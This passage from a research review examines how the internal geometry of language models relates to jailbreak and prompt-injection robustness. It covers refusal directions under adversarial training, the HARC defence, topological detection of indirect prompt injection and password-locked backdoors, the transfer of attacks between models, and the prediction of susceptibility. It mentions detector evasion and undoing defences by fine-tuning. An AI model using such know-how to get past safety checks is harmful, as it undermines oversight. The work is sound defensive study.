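At step 50, no attack succeeded because the model refused everything. As it became useful again, attacks began to work, and tests with replayed attacks greatly understated its vulnerability. At step 500, 57.8% of replayed attacks succeeded against the copy with ordinary fine-tuning, but it needlessly refused only 7.6% of requests. It gave fully helpful answers to 21.7% of the harmless prompts, slightly fewer than the R2D2 copy. Yu and colleagues also found that R2D2 raised needless refusals on their Mistral model from 7.6% to 20%.

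To track how the geometry changed during training, Lan and colleagues compared average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at several layers and token positions. They selected the direction with the strongest influence on refusal-related activations, excluding any whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Up to step 100, the selected direction was in a late layer. By step 250, it had moved to the first layer, around the time attacks began to succeed.

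The move to an early layer can't by itself explain robustness. In the copy with ordinary fine-tuning, the best direction had already moved to an early layer by step 50, yet that copy was far less robust throughout. The amount of rotation didn't predict robustness either. By step 500, the main directions had turned by up to 43 degrees in the R2D2 copy and 53 degrees in the other. The selection rule also makes the move harder to interpret, because a late direction that still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones can be disqualified if removing it has become too disruptive. There was only one run of each kind, so the timing could also be a coincidence.

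The effective number of directions stayed close to 1.24, so Lan and colleagues conclude that R2D2 reorganizes refusal without spreading it over more dimensions. Researchers including Wollschläger and colleagues disagree about how many dimensions refusal has. This figure doesn't settle the disagreement because it describes how average differences vary between layers and positions, whereas Labunets's stable rank describes how individual prompts vary at one layer. The average could look the same even if different harmful prompts came to use different directions.

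Removing the best direction at step 500 unexpectedly made the model refuse more. The success rate of replayed attacks fell from 25.0% to 0.3%, needless refusals rose from 22.8% to 36.4%, and fully helpful answers fell from 25.0% to 16.7%. Removing three directions stopped every replayed attack but raised needless refusals to 96.8%. The geometry clearly affects behaviour here, but Lan and colleagues could not separate its effect on attacks from its effect on harmless requests. Some of the drop in attack success may also come from disturbing the attack prompts themselves, since the intervention changed the first layer and they did not remake the attacks for the altered model.

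### Coupling harmfulness and refusal

Chua and colleagues designed their method, HARC, around the gap between recognizing harm and refusing. It trains harmful requests to produce high readings along both the harmfulness and the refusal direction, so that an attack can't get through by lowering only one. If a request's representations have cosines p_harm and p_ref with the two directions, the loss on a harmful request is

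max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref),

which reaches zero once both cosines are at least 0.5. On a harmless request it is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalizes any positive reading. A second version applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because a model that missed the harm in a prompt may still register it while answering.

HARC also trains on examples of refusals and penalizes changes to the model's predictions on harmless conversations. Chua and colleagues added these parts one at a time, which shows how much the geometric part contributes. The harmfulness scores below are averages across three kinds of attack. They are an automated judge's ratings of the replies, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

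| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, harmfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, needless refusals | Qwen 2.5 7B, harmfulness | Qwen 2.5 7B, needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 10.9% | 0.63 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.18 | 23.9% | 0.31 | 33.9% |
| Adding the penalty on changes | 0.23 | 6.5% | 0.40 | 9.6% |
| Adding coupling in the prompt only | 0.12 | 3.9% | 0.15 | 5.7% |
| Adding coupling in the reply only | 0.11 | 7.8% | 0.22 | 10.4% |
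| Adding both | 0.12 | 3.5% | 0.17 | 2.6% |

Refusal examples account for much of the improvement, but they also make the models refuse far more harmless requests. The penalty on changes removes that side effect but makes the models somewhat less robust. Coupling then roughly halves the remaining harmfulness scores without bringing back the needless refusals. Coupling at both positions is no better against attacks than coupling in the prompt alone, though it gives the fewest needless refusals.

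The geometry changed roughly as intended. In the trained layers, the harmfulness and refusal directions became more closely aligned, and prompts that used personas or rewriting moved into the region of plainly harmful requests. Requests disguised as code stayed among the harmless ones, and robustness to them improved least. On Llama, their score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, while the score for rewritten requests fell from 0.47 to 0.06. This is what one would expect if the movement mattered, but the comparison covers only two attacks because the robustness tests left out persona prompts.

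It is less clear that coupling the directions causes the improvement. The loss has no term for the angle between them. It raises two readings on harmful requests and lowers both on harmless ones, so the models might improve simply because the two kinds of request are more widely separated, and the closer alignment of the directions could be a by-product. Testing a version that widens the separation while keeping the directions apart would help to decide between these explanations.

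HARC barely changed either small model's average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction following and conversation. Its side effects are clearer in larger models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the average harmfulness score over four attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.06, but accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell, from 93.2% to 89.6%. On Qwen 2.5 72B, needless refusals rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on a second test.

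Someone who has the weights can also easily undo HARC. Further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned the 8-billion-parameter Llama to its original behaviour, while a defence that changes the representations more broadly remained partly effective until about 400. Chua and colleagues attribute this to HARC changing only a small part of the representation, which they say is also why the model loses little ability. They did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC, such as prompts written to keep both readings low.

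## Comparing whole models by their activations and their behaviour

Researchers can also compare models without interpreting any direction. Some measures summarize the shape of a whole cloud of activations, some compare two models' representations, and some use only the models' answers.

### The shape of a cloud of activations

Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points at every scale. It grows a ball around each point and connects two points when their balls touch. At first every point is its own cluster, and the clusters merge as the balls grow. The connections can enclose a hole, forming a loop, which vanishes once the balls are large enough to connect the points across it. The method records the ball size at which each cluster and loop appears and vanishes.

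Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four clusters. At a distance of 1, neighbouring corners connect, leaving a single cluster and a loop. At 1.41, opposite corners connect and the loop vanishes. Doubling the length of the sides would double both distances, but there would still be one loop.

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The data came from more than 62,000 inputs, each combining a user's request with a retrieved document. In the poisoned inputs, the document contained an instruction planted by an attacker, a technique called indirect prompt injection. At each layer, the representation of an input's last token supplied one data point.

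Poisoned clouds were usually more spread out than clean ones. They had fewer loops, and these appeared at larger distances and lasted longer. The table shows how many more loops the clean clouds had in three of the models.

| Layer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 80 | 119 | 59 |
| 16 | 18 | 155 | 49 |
| 24 | 80 | 154 | 117 |
| 32 | 192 | 166 | −136 |

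The pattern reversed in the last layer of Phi-3-mini, and the number of loops showed no consistent trend in Llama 3 70B. The most informative statistic in Mistral was the average distance at which clusters merge. This equals the average link length in the shortest network that joins all the points, so it mainly measures spread. Poisoned inputs might be more spread out only because the planted instructions came from several collections and made the texts more varied. Adding equally varied but harmless instructions to the clean documents would test this.

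### Detecting attacks or forecasting fragility?

Fay and colleagues trained a classifier on these statistics, and it distinguished clean clouds from poisoned ones perfectly in every model. But each cloud contained 4,096 inputs, all clean or all poisoned, while a monitor usually has to judge one input at a time. The test was also easier than it looks, because the training and test clouds must have shared many inputs. For each layer, the researchers drew 64 clean and 64 poisoned clouds, so each input appeared in about eight clouds on average.

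A simpler method, a linear classifier, did nearly as well on the harder task of recognizing individual poisoned inputs. In Mistral, it had at least 99.5% accuracy in all five layers tested. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods can detect these attacks and present persistent homology mainly as a way to describe how the representations differ.

They also tested attacks from a public contest, including some that contestants had designed to evade an activation-based detector. In one layer of Mistral, the clean cloud had 12 loops and the attacked cloud had four. However, the clean cloud started with 64 clusters and the attacked one with 50. Every distinct point starts as its own cluster, so the attacked cloud apparently had fewer distinct points, which alone could reduce the number of loops.

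The results were less consistent for attacks that fine-tune a model to give wrong answers unless the prompt contains a password. In Llama 3 8B, representations without the password had fewer loops, and these appeared at larger distances, much as with the poisoned documents. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern in early layers, but in later layers the loops appeared at larger distances when the password was present. The interpretation of this distance would therefore reverse between early and later layers.

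An analysis by Fay and colleagues comes closer to predicting whether an attack will succeed. For each input, they took the 30 nearest representations and divided their variance outside the main direction by their variance along it. Compared with clean inputs, this ratio was higher in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B when the model carried out the planted instruction, and lower when it refused. But the ratio was also higher when the model ignored the instruction, so a high value doesn't show that the attack succeeded.

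All of these measurements compare attacked inputs with clean ones. To forecast fragility, researchers would need to compare the clouds of activations that clean inputs produce in many models and check whether the clouds' shapes predict which models are easiest to attack. Fay and colleagues did not test this.

### Why image attacks rarely transfer

Comparing the representations of two models can also help predict whether an attack made for one will work on the other. Text attacks on language models often transfer in this way, and so do altered images made for ordinary classifiers. Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, are a puzzling exception. Altered images can make these models answer harmful requests, but such images rarely work on a model they weren't made for. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* (2024) examined this in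 more than 40 open models.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to where the attack acts. In many vision-language models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a projector converts them into vectors that the language model can process. Each model has its own projector, so they treat an altered image as a change to the language model's internal representation. They argue that attacks on a shared input such as text can transfer, but attacks on representations transfer only if the models' geometries align.

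Their proof uses two networks that compute the same score. The first computes w·h from its representation h. The second rotates both h and w, which leaves the score unchanged for every input. Any altered input therefore affects both networks equally, as it did in the rotated toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues. But adding the same vector δ to both representations can change the two scores by different amounts. If w is (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second, adding δ = (1, 0) raises the first score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

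If two networks differ only by a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first changes the second's score too, but the average size of that change is only about √(2/(πH)) of the change in the first's score. That is 3.5% in 512 dimensions, and the change is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help. Real networks don't differ only by random rotations, so this calculation shows why attacks can fail to transfer but can't predict how often they will.

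Gupta and colleagues found the expected pattern in ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Pixel attacks made for one network worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Attacks on internal layers mostly failed to transfer, although some attacks on the first layer transferred. However, the allowed changes were large. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit, 0.25, was about eight times the usual 8/255.

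### Which similarity matters?

Gupta and colleagues attacked language models by altering the vectors that enter the first layer, rather than the text. These attacks rarely transferred between independently developed models, but they transferred consistently between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in their fine-tuning.

To compare the models' geometries, the researchers gave pairs of models the same 100 texts and averaged the cosine between the two models' representations of each text. The average was above 0.9 for any two versions of the Llama model and below 0.05 for any two independent models, so it separated the pairs where attacks transferred from those where they mostly didn't. But these are two extreme groups, and the Llama versions also had similar weights and behaviour. The result doesn't show whether an average cosine of 0.6, for example, would predict more transfer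 than one of 0.3.

A second measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the pattern of similarities among the texts in one model with the pattern in the other. It was above 0.99 for the related models but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. Rotating one model's representations doesn't change this measure, but the proof shows that a rotation alone can stop an attack from transferring. The measure is therefore a poor choice for predicting this kind of transfer, though it is a standard way to compare networks.

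Evidence from vision-language models makes it even harder to choose a measure. Gupta and colleagues first took 16 models, made text attacks against pairs of them without using any images, and tested each attack on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with the pair used to make the attack. Sharing an image encoder made little difference.

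Gupta and colleagues then compared how the models represented 100 ordinary images. Just after the projector, no two models had similar representations. By the last layer, models built on the same language model represented the images similarly again. When the researchers altered the vectors just after the projector instead of the image itself, the attacks transferred.

This supports the idea that the projector blocks image attacks, but also shows that similarity at the attacked layer can be a misleading predictor of transfer. Attacks made at that layer transferred even though the representations there were dissimilar, probably because similar language models processed the altered vectors. Predicting transfer may therefore require comparing how later layers respond to a change, as well as where ordinary inputs lie in representation space. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*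 (2026), a later version of the work, reports that aligning models' representations restored transfer for image attacks and for internal attacks on language models.

Similarity can also help predict the transfer of attacks written as text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) tested 33 attacks on 20 open language models. Attacks transferred more often between models that represented harmless prompts similarly. Attacks that were stronger against the original model also transferred more often. Researchers can measure the similarity without attacking the second model, so they can use it to forecast transfer. Training one model to imitate another on harmless prompts made their representations more similar and increased transfer. However, imitation also makes the models behave more alike, which could itself increase transfer.

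A model with unusual geometry may resist attacks developed on other models but still be easy to attack directly. The similarity of two models can therefore help predict whether attacks transfer between them, but it does not show how vulnerable either model is.

### Locating models by their answers

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict each model's vulnerability without using its activations. They give every model the same prompts and turn each answer into a vector with a separate text encoder. If μ and μ′ are the lists of vectors for two models' answers to m prompts, the distance between the models is

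‖μ − μ′‖ / √m.

For example, if two models give identical answers to one prompt, and the vectors for their answers to a second prompt are 1 apart, the distance between the models is 1/√2, or 0.71. Helm and colleagues compute this distance for every pair of models, then place the models in an eight-dimensional map that preserves the distances as well as possible. Models that answer alike end up close together, so a new model's attack success rate can be predicted from its position and the known rates of other models.

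They collected answers from 82 models from 24 providers, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used the 79 with complete data for prediction. The 2,622 prompts were the final messages of multi-turn attacks, sent without the earlier turns. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of 30 common refusal phrases and was at least ten characters long. This rule can count an irrelevant answer as a success, but on a sample of prompts, the models' attack success rates correlated at 0.86 with those from a language model judge.

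In each of 200 trials, Helm and colleagues used 50 models with known success rates to predict the rates of the other 29. They also tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models, and scored the result by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong in that quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter that the method flags. The area averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.25.

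With 50 prompts per model, position alone scored 0.87. Combining it with direct sampling, which counts how many of the 50 attacks succeeded, raised the score to 0.94. Direct sampling received 84% of the weight in this combination on average, but only 17% with one prompt per model.

### What position adds to counting

Position is most useful when there are few prompts, because direct sampling is then very noisy. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, an estimate from five prompts has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 points for 50 prompts. With five prompts, position scored 0.67 at identifying the most vulnerable models, and direct sampling scored 0.59. Combining the two reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by 5.2 percentage points compared with direct sampling alone, but by only 0.3 points with 50 prompts.

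Helm and colleagues also tested the Rasch model, a simple method from educational testing. It gives each language model a susceptibility s and each prompt a difficulty d, and estimates the probability that an attack succeeds as

1 / (1 + e^−(s − d)).

The probability is 50% if s equals d and 73% if s is one unit higher than d. Estimating the difficulties from the known models' results corrects for luck in the choice of prompts. For example, a new model that answers five of ten prompts that most models refuse is probably more vulnerable than one that answers five of ten prompts that most models answer.

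The Rasch model was more accurate than position alone with ten or more prompts, although it uses only whether each attack succeeded. Position still added some information. With five prompts, combining position, the Rasch model and direct sampling gave an average error of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

These methods set the baseline for measures based on activations. A correlation between internal geometry and attack success has little practical use if ten test prompts and a simple statistical model predict the outcome better. To be useful, an internal measure would have to predict more accurately with the same number of prompts, or predict the success of new kinds of attack that the test prompts don't represent.

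The main version of the behavioural method uses attacks as its prompts, so it doesn't predict vulnerability before any attack has been made. Refusals tend to resemble each other, so a model's position partly reflects how often it has already refused. Harmless prompts provide a better test. When Helm and colleagues built the map from 70 prompts labelled non-harmful, its predictions were about as accurate as those from a typical harmful category. This suggests that ordinary answers contain information about vulnerability. However, these prompts came from the same collection of attacks, and cautious models may still have refused some that looked suspicious, so everyday requests would be a more convincing test.

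### Choosing defences and comparing system prompts

The map also helped with choosing defences. Helm and colleagues selected the example of a refused request that best protected one model when placed before each prompt, then used it on other models. Taking the example from the nearest model on the map lowered attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 points when it came from another model by the same provider. With the language model as judge, the difference between the two choices was only 0.9 points. The defence also made models less likely to answer harmless prompts. The models it was chosen for answered only 41% of them, down from 73% without it.

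Helm and colleagues repeated the prediction test on 100 versions of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Attack success ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Combining position with direct sampling identified the most vulnerable quarter of the versions with a score of 0.62 using five prompts and 0.86 using 50.

All 100 versions had the same weights, so any measure computed from the weights alone, such as a spectral norm or the overlap between output directions, would be identical for all of them. To predict these differences, an internal measure would have to use activations recorded with each system prompt.
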